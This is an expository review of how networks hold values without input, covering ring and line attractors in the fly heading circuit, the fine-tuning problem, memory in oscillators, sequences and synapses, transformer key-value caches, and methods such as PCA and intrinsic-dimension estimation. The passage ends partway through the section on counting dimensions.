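# Detecting low-dimensional internal variables maintained without input in neural network activations

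## What it means for a network to hold a value without input

In neuroscience and machine learning, a low-dimensional internal variable is a quantity that takes only a few numbers to describe and is encoded in the joint activity of many units. For example, a thousand neurons firing at different rates can together encode a single angle. The units may be nerve cells in a brain or the arithmetic elements of an artificial neural network, each of which adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on the result. Some internal variables follow the senses or the incoming text, while others keep their value after the input that set them has gone. Short-term memory and navigation both seem to need the second kind. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in recordings of activity, partly because "keeping a value" has several meanings.

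A fruit fly's brain can keep track of which way the fly is facing even when neither sight nor movement gives any clue to direction. One class of neurons has branches that divide a small ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, into wedges. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, fixed a fly's head in place, let the fly walk on a floating ball, and filmed these neurons with a protein that glows when they are active. They saw a single patch of activity, the "bump", whose position on the ring tracked the fly's heading. When a display showed a vertical stripe, the bump followed the stripe. In complete darkness, it still followed the fly's turns on the ball, with errors that built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump nearly always kept its position, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. The slow fading of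 the protein's glow could explain only about a hundredth of that time. The glow sometimes sank very low, yet when the fly set off again the bump came back where its last heading predicted, which suggests that a network can hold a value even when the recording doesn't show it.

A second class of neurons moves the bump in the dark. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found that half of these neurons fire more when the fly turns right and half when it turns left. Each half connects to the ring with a small sideways offset, so an imbalance between the halves moves the bump around the ring. These neurons update a heading that the circuit already holds, since the turning signal alone could not supply it. "Without input" therefore means that nothing from outside supplies the value, though other signals may change it. In a strict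 test, those signals should stop too. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, call a circuit "effectively autonomous" when its inputs are constant over time and do not favour any of the candidate states. This definition allows a uniform background drive, which many models of the heading circuit need.

### States, manifolds and attractors

The state of a network is the list of all its units' activities at one moment. Seelig and Jayaraman divided the ring into 16 regions, so each frame of their film gives 16 numbers, which define one point in a 16-dimensional space. As the fly turns through a full circle, that point travels around a closed loop. Activity stays near this loop, which is a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of states that contains it. A single number, the angle, gives the position on the loop.

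Why does the state stay near the loop, and why does it not slide along it? A model with two variables, which Zhao and Park (2016) use in *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories*, answers both questions:

τ_r dr/dt = r₀ − r

τ_θ dθ/dt = I(t)

Here r is the overall strength of the bump, θ is the heading, I(t) is the turning input, and the two constants τ set how quickly r and θ change. The first equation pulls r back to r₀. With r₀ = 2 and τ_r = 1, a disturbance that raises r to 3 decays to 2.37 after one unit of time and to 2.05 after three. The second equation has no such pull, so θ stays constant when the input is zero. If a disturbance moves θ from 40° to 55°, it stays at 55°. A push away from the ring (an off-manifold perturbation) therefore fades, while a push along the ring (an on-manifold perturbation) lasts. Much of the experimental work on held values consists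 of looking for this asymmetry.

A fixed point is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. An attractor is a set of states to which nearby states return after a small push. With zero input, every state on the circle r = r₀ in the model is a fixed point. No single point attracts its neighbours along the circle, but the circle as a whole attracts nearby states. The circle is therefore a continuous attractor, an attractor made of a continuum of fixed points, and is called a ring attractor because of its shape. A line attractor is a continuous attractor in the shape of a line. It suits a quantity with two ends, such as eye position or the balance of evidence between two options.

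Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, build a line attractor from just two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero. While both brackets are positive, adding the equations shows that the sum s = x₁ + x₂ obeys ds/dt = 2 − 2s, so s approaches 1 exponentially at a rate of 2. Subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ does not change. The pair therefore keeps whatever difference it starts with and corrects any error in the sum. Each unit alone would decay, but mutual inhibition exactly cancels the decay of the difference. Almost any small change to the weights upsets this balance and replaces the continuum of fixed points with a few isolated ones, or just one. The state then drifts along a slow manifold, much more slowly than it returns to the manifold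 after being pushed off it. A real network can presumably do no better than this.

### Ramps, and two senses of "periodic"

If I(t) in the ring model is constant, the angle grows in proportion to time. The network produces this ramp by integrating, so its current value is the running total of its input. Drift can also produce a ramp. On a slow manifold, the state slides in a fixed direction without input, and noise adds a random walk because nothing corrects errors along the manifold. According to Khona and Fiete, the variance of this random error after a time T grows as KT/N for a manifold of K dimensions in a circuit of N neurons, so larger circuits lose the stored value more slowly. Rats in darkness roughly fit this prediction. *Maintaining a Cognitive Map in Darkness* (2012) reviews studies in which their head-direction signal wanders at a steady rate with no preferred side, and the error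 is significant after two minutes.

The word "periodic" causes confusion here because it can describe either a variable's values or its motion in time. Heading is periodic because 360° is the same direction as 0°. Its values lie on a circle, and the state can stay at any of them indefinitely. Adding a constant ω to the second equation of the ring model gives τ_θ dθ/dt = ω + I(t). Without input, the state now moves around the same circle forever, completing each circuit in 2πτ_θ/ω units of time. This is a limit cycle, an attractor that is a closed loop around which the state keeps moving, and it is periodic in time. A plot of all the states visited, with time left out, looks identical in the two cases.

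A limit cycle keeps its phase, since a push along the loop makes the state permanently early or late. It cannot keep a heading, because its state keeps moving, but it is closely related to a structure that can. Khona and Fiete describe how a ring network with asymmetric connections produces a bump that circulates, and how two such networks with opposite asymmetries, once coupled, hold the bump still until a turning signal favours one of them. The fly's circuit looks very much like that design. Zhao and Park count limit cycles as continuous attractors, while Ságodi and colleagues' definition excludes them because it requires the state to stop. The stricter definition is more helpful for questions about memory.

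### How quickly a value fades

Artificial networks usually advance in discrete steps. Close to a fixed point, a small departure h from it follows an approximately linear rule:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A determines how the present state shapes the next one, and B how the input u enters. For a nonlinear network A is the Jacobian, the matrix that says how one update changes a small change in the state. An eigenvector of A is a direction that the update only stretches or shrinks, and the factor λ by which it does so is the eigenvalue. With no input, a component along that direction is λᵗ times its original size after t steps. Writing λᵗ as e^(−t/τ), for positive λ, gives the time constant

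τ = −1/ln|λ|

which is the number of steps the component takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. For λ = 0.9 it is about 9.5 steps, for λ = 0.99 about 99.5, and for λ = 1 the component never decays. (In models that run in continuous time, such as the ring, the corresponding "no decay" eigenvalue is 0, because there it measures a rate of change and not a factor per step.)

How close to 1 is close enough depends on the task. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this formula in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* to networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In their main example, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, while the reviews averaged about 175, so the memory was nearly permanent for this task.

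A steady input makes the leak harder to see. Suppose it adds c at every step. After ten steps the total is 10c with λ = 1 and 9.6c with λ = 0.99, a difference too small to detect in most recordings, although the first total grows without limit and the second levels off at 100c. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the component rotates as it shrinks. An eigenvalue of size 0.99 that turns the state by 18° per step produces a slowly decaying oscillation with a period of 20 steps. Over a short stretch it is easy to mistake for a limit cycle, but only a limit cycle returns to its original size after a push.

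People often estimate a timescale from recordings alone, by counting the steps it takes for a signal's correlation with its own past to fall to a stated level. If the input is pure noise, the correlation at a lag of k steps is λᵏ, and the estimate recovers τ. But if the input changes slowly, even a network with no memory will show a long timescale.

### Held, recomputed and driven variables

A ship's navigator can find the current bearing in several ways. One is to keep a single figure on a slate and update it at every turn, without recording the turns themselves. Another is to log every turn and add up the whole list whenever someone asks for the bearing. A third is to read the compass. In calm conditions, all three methods give the same answer.

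A variable is held if the network's own dynamics maintain its value without input. It is recomputed if the network calculates it again at each step from earlier inputs that are still stored. A recomputed variable looks continuous even though its value isn't carried from one step to the next. A variable is driven if it follows the current input and changes or vanishes with it.

A recording of a network's correct outputs, however long, can't show whether the network maintains a value, recomputes it from stored records, or reads it from current input. Interventions can distinguish these cases. If the network maintains the value, changing it makes every later output wrong by the same amount. If the network recomputes the value from stored records, changing the latest output doesn't affect the next one, and only a change to the records has a lasting effect. If the network reads the value from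 current input, it can't report the value once that input is removed.

One network can also switch between these cases. The stripe largely drives the fly's bump while it is in view, and the network holds the bump when the fly stands in the dark. The network is still holding a value when the fly turns in the dark, because it has to keep the old heading to add the turn to it.

### What counts as a step

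All of this presupposes a clock, and in artificial networks there is more than one candidate.

A recurrent network updates its state by h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the newest input and F is the same function at every step. Because F can be applied indefinitely, fixed points, attractors and time constants keep their ordinary meanings.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works differently. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each layer adds its output to this vector, called the residual stream. Each layer also has its own weights, so even if we treat the layer number as time, there is no single repeated update to search for fixed points. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) notes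 that the stack is short, between 6 and about 100 layers, and concludes that attractors need finite-time substitutes there. Because layers only add to the residual stream, anything in it persists across layers unless a later layer cancels it.

A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it gives an output, so we can again ask whether the state settles. But the model can run all its loops on one token, and a value that is stable across those loops may never reach the next token.

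A language model's memory of a text has to lie along the axis of token position, since each new token starts a complete run through the layers. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, criticizes control theorists for routinely conflating the run through the layers with the generation of tokens, though the first is deterministic and brief while the second is random and open-ended. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, draw a further distinction because some designs make several passes per input token and others process several tokens per pass. A claim that a model "maintains" a variable is therefore incomplete unless it names the axis.

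### What a transformer carries from one token to the next

When an ordinary transformer generates text, it carries two things from one token to the next: the token it has just emitted, which becomes part of the input, and a store of activations called the key-value cache. For every token, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream and adds them to the cache. For a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with all the keys, and returns a mixture of the values, with the best matches weighted most heavily. In GPT-2 small, each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache, and later tokens do not change them.

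There are two objections to saying that a transformer holds a value in its cache, even though generation can be described as a dynamical system. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes it as a state update in which the cache is the memory and each token appends to it. The first objection is that the cache grows with every token, so the full state never returns to an earlier one. As Farid points out, talk of attractors can therefore only concern the state's projection onto recent tokens. The second, more serious objection is that everything in the cache follows from the text. Pakniyat proves that storing keys and values is exactly equivalent to recomputing them, since later tokens cannot influence the activations of earlier ones. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. They deleted the cache, recomputed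 everything at each step, and, always choosing the most likely token, got the same 30 tokens as with the cache every time. The same variable can therefore be stored in one implementation and recomputed in another, with no difference in behaviour.

The cache is more like the logbook than the slate. Its entries last because the software does not erase them, and no dynamics restore an entry if someone disturbs it. The cache holds intermediate results as well as raw inputs, so a later token can read a running total from an earlier one and update it. Mozer and colleagues explain that the network's depth limits how many times this can happen. Each update must take place in a deeper layer than the one that produced the old total, so the total eventually reaches the last layer. They add that looping the layers at each token allows more updates but does not remove the limit. Many quantities avoid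 the limit because the network can compute them without updating a total step by step. A sum over the whole text, for instance, does not require the partial sums in order.

A model that writes "the number is 42" in its reasoning receives the number as input from then on. This counts as holding the value without input only if the transcript is considered part of the system, since the transcript is itself input to the network. Without a written note, a model's answers can contradict each other. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast), an older Google model, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. Consistent answers would not show that a model holds a number, because it could also produce them by choosing replies that fit its earlier ones.

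For a transformer, the useful question is usually whether a later token depends on the stored original words or on a stored summary that some earlier position computed from them. This is narrower than asking whether the network holds a value.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

1. Shape. The states lie near a line, a ring or some other simple figure, and position on it matches a meaningful quantity. Khona and Fiete stress that low dimension and stability are necessary for attractor dynamics but not sufficient, because a simple input, or a narrow feedforward connection from somewhere else, produces simple states in a network that maintains nothing.

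2. Persistence. The value outlasts the event that set it, ideally by much longer than a single unit's own memory. This rules out a purely momentary response, but a lingering input or a stored record of the past would give the same result.

3. Withdrawal of input. The experimenter removes whatever could supply the value and the value remains, as with the fly at rest in the dark. In a transformer this is awkward to arrange, because replacing the coming text with filler still leaves all the earlier text in the cache.

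4. Perturbation. The experimenter pushes the state directly. If the variable is held, pushes away from the manifold fade and pushes along it last. Khona and Fiete note that this also helps to locate the mechanism, since a region that merely reads out the value from elsewhere should not retain a push along the manifold once the pushing stops.

5. Analysis of the equations or weights. With the full update rule in hand, one can solve for the fixed points under zero input, compute the Jacobian at each, and check for one eigenvalue near 1 along the manifold and smaller ones across it. This explains why a value persists and predicts for how long. It is routine for small recurrent networks and possible for only a few brain circuits. For an ordinary transformer the corresponding analysis has to trace which cached activations the later computation uses, since there is no fixed-size state whose resting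 points one could solve for.

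## Theory: how a recurrent network can keep a continuous value

A neuron's membrane voltage returns to rest within tens of milliseconds of a brief input, and the effect of a signal at a synapse rarely lasts more than a few hundred milliseconds. Yet animals can remember a direction or location for many seconds. Most theories attribute this to recurrent connections, through which neurons keep driving one another after the input ends.

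### Feedback that cancels the leak

The simplest such network is a single unit, or a group of identical units, whose activity r leaks away with time constant τ and which excites itself with strength w:

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I(t)

Collecting the terms in r gives −(1 − w)r, so without input the activity decays with an effective time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is 100 milliseconds, this time constant is 0.1 seconds at w = 0, 1 second at w = 0.9, and 10 seconds at w = 0.99. At w = 1 the feedback cancels the leak at every level of activity, and r stays wherever the last input left it. The equation then reduces to τ dr/dt = I(t), so the unit adds up its input over time. If w is larger than 1, activity grows until something else limits it.

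The two mutually inhibiting units described earlier achieve the same thing without exciting each other. When one unit becomes more active, it suppresses the other and so receives less inhibition itself, which amounts to positive feedback.

### A bump that can rest anywhere

A line has two ends and a heading has none, so models of heading arrange their neurons in a ring, ordered by the direction each one prefers. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) uses a typical rule for the fly's compass, in which the connection between neurons j and k has the weight

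W = J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)

Ságodi and colleagues use J_E = 4 and J_I = −2.4, which makes the weight between two neurons positive when their preferred headings are less than 53° apart and negative when they are farther apart. Local excitation keeps an active group of neurons firing, while broad inhibition stops the activity from spreading and suppresses other groups, leaving a single bump of activity.

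To see why the bump can rest at any heading, it helps to treat the ring as a continuum, as Wang and Zhang (2020) do in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*:

τ ∂u(θ,t)/∂t = −u(θ,t) + (1/2π) ∫ w(θ−φ) g(u(φ,t)) dφ

Here u(θ,t) is the state of the neuron that prefers heading θ, w is the connection weight, and g turns a neuron's state into its firing rate. Take w = b cos(θ−φ) with b positive, and let a neuron fire at rate 1 when u is above zero and stay silent otherwise. Now try a bump of height A centred on some heading θ₀, so that u = A cos(θ−θ₀). The neurons within 90° of θ₀ fire. Adding up their effects over that half-circle gives a feedback of (b/π) cos(θ−θ₀), which has the same shape and the same centre as the bump that produced it. The whole equation shrinks to

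τ dA/dt = −A + b/π

The height returns to b/π after any disturbance, but θ₀ has dropped out, so nothing pulls the bump towards one heading or another. This is because the weights depend only on the difference between two headings, a symmetry that means rotating any resting pattern produces another one.

One ring can also hold more than one kind of pattern. Wang and Zhang added a term c cos 2(θ−φ) to the weights and found a second family of resting states, with two bumps on opposite sides of the ring. In simulations with b = 3 and c = 2, both families looked stable. If the double bump turned at half the animal's speed, every neuron would still fire for just one heading, so recording one cell at a time would not reveal whether the network held one bump or two.

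### Moving the bump

Symmetric weights cannot make the bump travel. Wang and Zhang prove that with such weights, and constant input, an energy function decreases until the activity comes to rest. Turning the bump takes an asymmetric influence. The fly model that Ságodi and colleagues analyse adds connections of strength v sin(θ−φ), where v is the animal's turning velocity. In the continuous ring above, the bump then sends itself an extra input of (v/π) sin(θ−θ₀), which raises activity on one flank and lowers it on the other. Substituting this into the equation gives

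dθ₀/dt = v/(bτ)

The bump moves at a speed proportional to the velocity signal, regardless of its position, and stops when the signal stops. With b = 3, τ = 0.1 seconds and v = 0.3, it moves one radian (57°) per second.

A real circuit needs extra neurons to produce the asymmetry, because synapses do not change strength each time an animal turns. In the fly, these neurons are the left-turning and right-turning populations described earlier. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* derives the best input pattern for updating the heading and finds that this pattern closely matches the fly's anatomy, in which the two populations balance each other when the fly is at rest.

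### The fine-tuning objection

All of this depends on weights that are exactly right. Suppose that in the two-unit network each unit inhibits the other slightly too weakly, by a fraction ε:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − (1−ε)x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − (1−ε)x₁]₊

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dd/dt = −εd for the difference d = x₁ − x₂. Every value of d was previously a resting point, but now only d = 0 is. If ε is 1% and one unit of time is 100 milliseconds, a stored difference of 0.6 falls to 0.54 after one second, 0.22 after ten and 0.03 after thirty. If the inhibition is instead 1% too strong, the difference grows until one unit silences the other after about five seconds, and the network then stores only which unit was ahead, not the size of the difference.

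Ságodi and colleagues worked out every way this network can break. A small random change to its weights leaves one stable point with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, so the line has zero probability of surviving. Rings also break up. When they added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a six-neuron compass model, its continuum of resting states was reduced to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. Another common ring design, with weights that fall off as a bell curve, has no continuum at finite size, since with N neurons it has only N stable positions.

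A recent model of the fly's compass shows how precisely a network's weights must be set to hold a continuous value. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) trained networks with wiring taken from maps of real fly brains, and every wiring produced a ring attractor by criteria fixed in advance. The Jacobian's slowest multiplier, which would be 1 for a perfect memory, ranged from 0.991 to 1.044 across the networks. At 0.991, a stored value decays with a time constant of about 110 updates. At 1.044, a small departure grows almost threefold in about 23 updates, until the network's nonlinearity limits it. A uniform change to all the weights moves the multiplier away from 1.

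Synapses in a living brain fluctuate constantly, and every step of training alters an artificial network's weights. Taken strictly, then, the objection is right.

### What survives a small error

Ságodi and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters much less than it seems. In the example above, the line stayed in place after the error, but its points were no longer all resting points. The sum of the two activities still settles at a rate of about 2, while the difference drifts at a rate of 0.01, so a state pushed off the line returns to it about two hundred times faster than it drifts along it.

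A theorem that the mathematician Neil Fenichel proved in the 1970s makes this general. Write y for position along the continuous attractor and z for displacement away from it. After a change of size ε, the dynamics take the form

dy/dt = ε g(y, z, ε)

dz/dt = h(y, z, ε)

The theorem guarantees that for small enough ε, a manifold of the same shape remains within a distance of order ε of the original. States that start on it stay on it, except perhaps at its edges, and nearby states still return to it. The theorem requires that the original attractor is bounded, the equations are smooth, and the pull toward the manifold is clearly stronger than any motion along it. The last condition is called normal hyperbolicity. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same theorem to a network trained to make context-dependent decisions, and argues that the network's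 slow line persists as the task's inputs vary, as long as the fixed points attached to the line do not lose or gain stability.

Conversely, if the fastest drift anywhere on a slow manifold is η, some change to the dynamics no larger than η would turn the manifold into a perfect continuous attractor. The maximum drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from this ideal. It also limits the memory error, because the average displacement from the stored value after a time t is at most ηt. In the two-unit example, the drift never exceeds about 0.01 per unit of time, so the error after one second is at most about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference that began at 0.6 fell by 0.06 in that time.

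Over long times the bound is not useful, and what the network remembers depends on how the remaining fixed points are arranged. On a ring there are two typical outcomes. If stable points alternate with saddles (here, points that attract from off the ring and repel along it), a stored angle drifts to the nearest stable point and stays there. If no fixed points remain, the ring becomes a limit cycle and the stored angle eventually passes through every value.

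To test whether training leads to such solutions, Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks of several standard designs, with up to 256 units and with noise added to their states. In one task, the network received a turning velocity for 256 steps and had to output the heading. In the other, it was shown a target on a circle and had to output the target's position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. All the networks that learned their task well had an attracting slow manifold of the right shape, most often a ring of alternating stable points and saddles. In a few, the state kept circulating on a slow torus (the surface of a doughnut), while the output angle hardly changed.

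In the heading task, errors stayed within the predicted bound for the 256 steps used in training. Networks with nearly equal errors at that point could differ greatly later, and those with more fixed points ended up with smaller errors. These results give the theory some support. However, good performance over the trained duration is a poor guide to how long a memory will last. The theorem also assumes a continuous attractor and describes only its neighbourhood, so it cannot rule out good solutions elsewhere.

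Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, judge standard networks less favorably. They trained LSTMs and GRUs, which use learned gates to control how much of the old state to keep. On the heading task these networks again formed alternating stable points and saddles, which Gu and colleagues describe as a shattered manifold, and on the delay task they failed to learn. A network in which a pool of inhibitory units divides the activity of the others, as inhibition seems to do in much of the cortex, did much better. On the delay task almost all of its fixed points were neutral along the ring, and its top drift speed was between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. Ságodi and colleagues had also found slow rings in LSTMs and GRUs, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call alternating points a broken ring or an adequate one,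 which depends on how fast the state slides between them.

### Memory in rhythms

A recurrent network can also preserve a graded value without a continuous attractor, as the phase of a limit cycle. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, start from the fact that a limit cycle persists under small changes to the weights. Such a change may alter the cycle's period and shape, but the phase still has no preferred value. Several independent oscillators can store several phases. If their periods have no common multiple, their joint state winds around a torus without ever repeating, which makes the attractor quasi-periodic.

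A shift stored in an oscillator's phase is hard to read because the phase keeps advancing, so the shift is visible only against a reference that did not shift. Park and colleagues therefore propose a compass made of two oscillators with the same period. Clockwise turns advance one, anticlockwise turns advance the other, and the difference between their phases represents the heading. Signals from the two oscillators travel along delay lines and coincide at a place that depends on this difference. The activity of the neurons around that place, averaged over a cycle, forms a steady bump. Imaging of the fly's compass is too slow to show the oscillation, so on this evidence alone the mechanism would look just like a ring attractor.

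This proposal also has a tuning problem, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. If one oscillator has a period of 100 milliseconds and the other 100.1, their relative phase drifts by about 3.6° per second, and the heading is off by more than 100° after half a minute. They suggest that fixed physical quantities, such as the time a signal takes to cross between the brain's hemispheres, could keep the periods equal. That may be easier than balancing thousands of synapses, but those quantities would then have to be precise.

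They also found that artificial networks learned tasks with long delays better when they began training as a collection of oscillators. But the oscillations had often disappeared by the end of training, so the result supports the idea that oscillations help networks learn more than the idea that trained networks use them to store information.

### Memory that moves from cell to cell

In many experiments neurons don't fire steadily while an animal remembers. They fire briefly, one group after another. The simplest network that behaves in this way is a feedforward chain, in which each unit excites only the next:

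dr_i/dt = −r_i + r_(i−1)

A pulse of any size passes down the chain, and a hundred units preserve it for roughly a hundred times as long as one unit would. The summed activity stays almost constant until the pulse reaches the end, so a downstream neuron that adds up the activities receives a steady signal. The chain's only resting state is silence. Every eigenvalue of its Jacobian equals −1, the decay rate of a single unit, so calculating the chain's memory from the eigenvalues would underestimate it a hundredfold.

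A plain chain delays its input but doesn't accumulate it. Brown, Cho and colleagues (2026) set out to explain how a sequence could do both in *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences*. Mice ran down a virtual corridor while towers appeared on the left and right. They then had to remember which side had shown more towers while running through a stretch without any, and turn to that side. Neurons in four brain regions fired in sequence along the corridor, and many fired more before turns to one side than to the other.

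In their first model, each position in the corridor has a left neuron and a right neuron that inhibit each other. A gating signal lifts the pair at the mouse's current position above threshold. While the gate is open, the pair works much like the two-unit line attractor, and the difference between its activities stores the lead of one side over the other. When the mouse moves on, the gate closes and forward connections copy the difference to the next pair. The gating signal selects which cells store the lead but gives neither side an advantage, so the network still has to maintain the lead itself.

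Sequences still need fine-tuning. In the model's equations, the difference stays constant only if self-excitation and mutual inhibition together equal the rate of decay. Copying must also be precise. If each gate opens just as the previous one closes, a forward connection that is 2% too weak loses 2% of the remaining count at each step, and nearly half of the original count after 30 steps.

The second model stores the count as the position of a bump of activity. Each place in the corridor has its own row of neurons, one for each possible count, and shifter neurons move the bump along the row when a tower appears. A tower's signal reaches every shifter neuron in the row, but its effect is multiplied by the local activity, so only those near the bump respond.

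The two models predict different responses in single cells. In the first, a neuron should fire more as the evidence for its side builds up. In the second, it should fire only for a narrow range of counts. Brown and colleagues compared these predictions with recordings of 14,247 neurons from 26 mice. Neurons in the anterior cingulate and retrosplenial cortex mostly followed the first pattern, while those in the hippocampus mostly followed the second. In both cortical regions, the graded count was replaced by a left-or-right signal later in the corridor. Separate cells that read out the decision could explain this change. So could an integrator with slightly too much feedback, whose activity moves to one extreme or the other, as in the two-unit network with excess inhibition.

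These recordings fit the models but don't show that any of the four regions does the accumulating, because a region that received the count from elsewhere could have the same tuning. In the models, stimulating a single neuron should affect only neurons for later positions. In the model with competing chains that inhibit each other, the rest of the neuron's own chain should become more active and the opposite chain less active. In the bump model, strong enough stimulation should raise activity in a few later cells and lower it in a few others.

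### Memory without firing

A network may also hold a value in its synapses while its cells are nearly silent. A burst of firing strengthens some synapses for a fraction of a second to tens of seconds, depending on the process. The pattern of strengthened synapses stores what the burst represented, and a later, nonspecific input can restore the pattern of firing. A brief input changes the slower processes only a little, so they are poorly suited to an internal compass that must follow every turn.

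Silent storage could explain why the fly's bump returned to the correct place after its fluorescence had almost vanished, but so could firing too weak for the imaging to detect.

### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

All of these mechanisms keep a value after its input ends, so persistence alone cannot show which one a network uses. How errors grow is more informative. Remembered angles should gather around a few values on a ring of isolated stable points, after which the error stops growing. They should spread at random on a nearly perfect ring, and all drift in the same direction on a slow limit cycle.

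Direct pushes on the activity, and brief periods of silence, distinguish the mechanisms further:

| Mechanism | Activity during the delay | Push that changes the stored value | Push in another direction | All firing briefly silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous attractor or slow manifold | Usually steady | Lasts, with slow drift | Fades | Value lost |
| Paired oscillators | Rhythmic | Lasts as a shift in relative phase | Fades | Value lost if the rhythm depends on firing |
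| Gated sequence with feedback | Moves between cells | Lasts, in later cells only | Fades | Value lost |
| Feedforward chain | Moves between cells | Travels to the end, then vanishes | Also travels, uncorrected | Value lost |
| Synaptic storage | Weak or absent | Fades unless it alters the synapses | Fades | Value returns |

Testing whether a manifold is stable requires pushing the state away from it in more than one direction. Ságodi and colleagues examined a ten-unit network that a published method had built to have fixed points on a ring. Pushes within the plane of the ring decayed, but pushes out of that plane typically drove the state away permanently, even when they were a thousand times smaller. Testing only within the plane would have wrongly suggested that the ring was a usable memory.

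The third prediction is that the manifold keeps its shape when the input changes. If the network's own connections create the manifold, the same set of states should reappear in light and darkness and in different surroundings, because the connections have not changed. A manifold that the input creates should change shape when the input does. A network that fails this test may still hold a value, since a gated sequence uses different cells at each position.

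The fourth follows from the third and can be tested with only two cells. In a ring network, cells excite each other if their preferred headings are close but not if they are opposite, so only pairs with close headings should fire together, whatever the animal is doing. If a shared input causes the correlation instead, the correlation should weaken when that input is removed. Sleep is a natural test because it removes most sensory input. A region that only copies the ring's activity would show the same correlations, so this test can show that a ring exists somewhere upstream but not where.

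## Methods that recover lines, rings and tori from activity

Researchers must find a ring before they can test what happens when a state is pushed along it or away from it. They start with a table of activity that has one column for each unit and one row for each moment. Each row is one state, and together the rows form a cloud, often of thousands of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers then look for whether this cloud, or some projection of it, lies near a simple curve or surface, and what position along it represents.

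### Choosing the rows

In brain recordings, each row is a short slice of time. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat moves about, and found that their joint activity forms a torus (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*). They smoothed each neuron's spikes over about 50 milliseconds, took a sample every 50 milliseconds, and discarded waking moments when the rat moved slower than 2.5 centimetres per second. Discarding these moments is reasonable in a study of navigation, but it removes the most useful rows for testing whether a value persists while the animal stands still.

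Smoothing activity over time can make a signal seem to last longer than it does. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, smoothed over one second in their first pass through recordings of mouse head-direction cells, which makes any signal seem to last about a second. Once they knew which neurons encoded heading, they reduced the smoothing to a quarter of a second.

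In a language model, a row is the activation at one layer and one token, and the choice of token can change the shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave models short texts about three people who did something on different dates, followed by a question. At the last token of the prompt, the dates formed a circle when the question was who did it first, but clusters when it was about a season. Most studies of this kind take one token from each of many prompts. The resulting cloud of points can reveal a shape, but it has no time axis, so it contains no information about persistence.

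Averaging over repeated trials or prompts removes noise, but it can also remove the structure of interest. If a remembered angle drifts left on half the trials and right on the other half, the average doesn't drift. If half the trials sit in one cluster and half in another, the average lies between them, at a state the network never visits. Looking at single runs before averaging is safer.

### Reducing noise

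Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original axes with new ones. The first points in the direction in which the cloud spreads most, and each later one points in the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of units varies together, and the eigenvalues give the spread along them. A variable shared by many units produces variation concentrated in a few directions, while independent noise spreads over all of them, so keeping the first few components discards mostly noise.

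How many components to keep is a matter of judgement. A ring fits in a flat plane only if every neuron's firing rises and falls as a cosine of the heading. Real head-direction cells often fire over a narrower range, which bends the ring through more dimensions. Rybakken and colleagues kept six components for their ring, and warn that keeping too few can make separate parts of a curve cross. For example, a bent loop projected onto a plane may look like a figure of eight.

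The first principal component, the direction of greatest spread, may also be unrelated to the variable of interest. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that named a time and a day of the week. The first component mostly followed the clock time, while the days formed a circle in the second and third components. A plot of the first component alone would not have shown that circle.

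### Counting dimensions

The number of components needed to contain a curve is usually larger than the curve's own dimension, which is called the intrinsic dimension. A ring that bends through six dimensions still has an intrinsic dimension of one.

One popular estimator, TWO-NN, comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. On a surface of m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵐ, and it follows that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the cumulative distribution

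F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵐ

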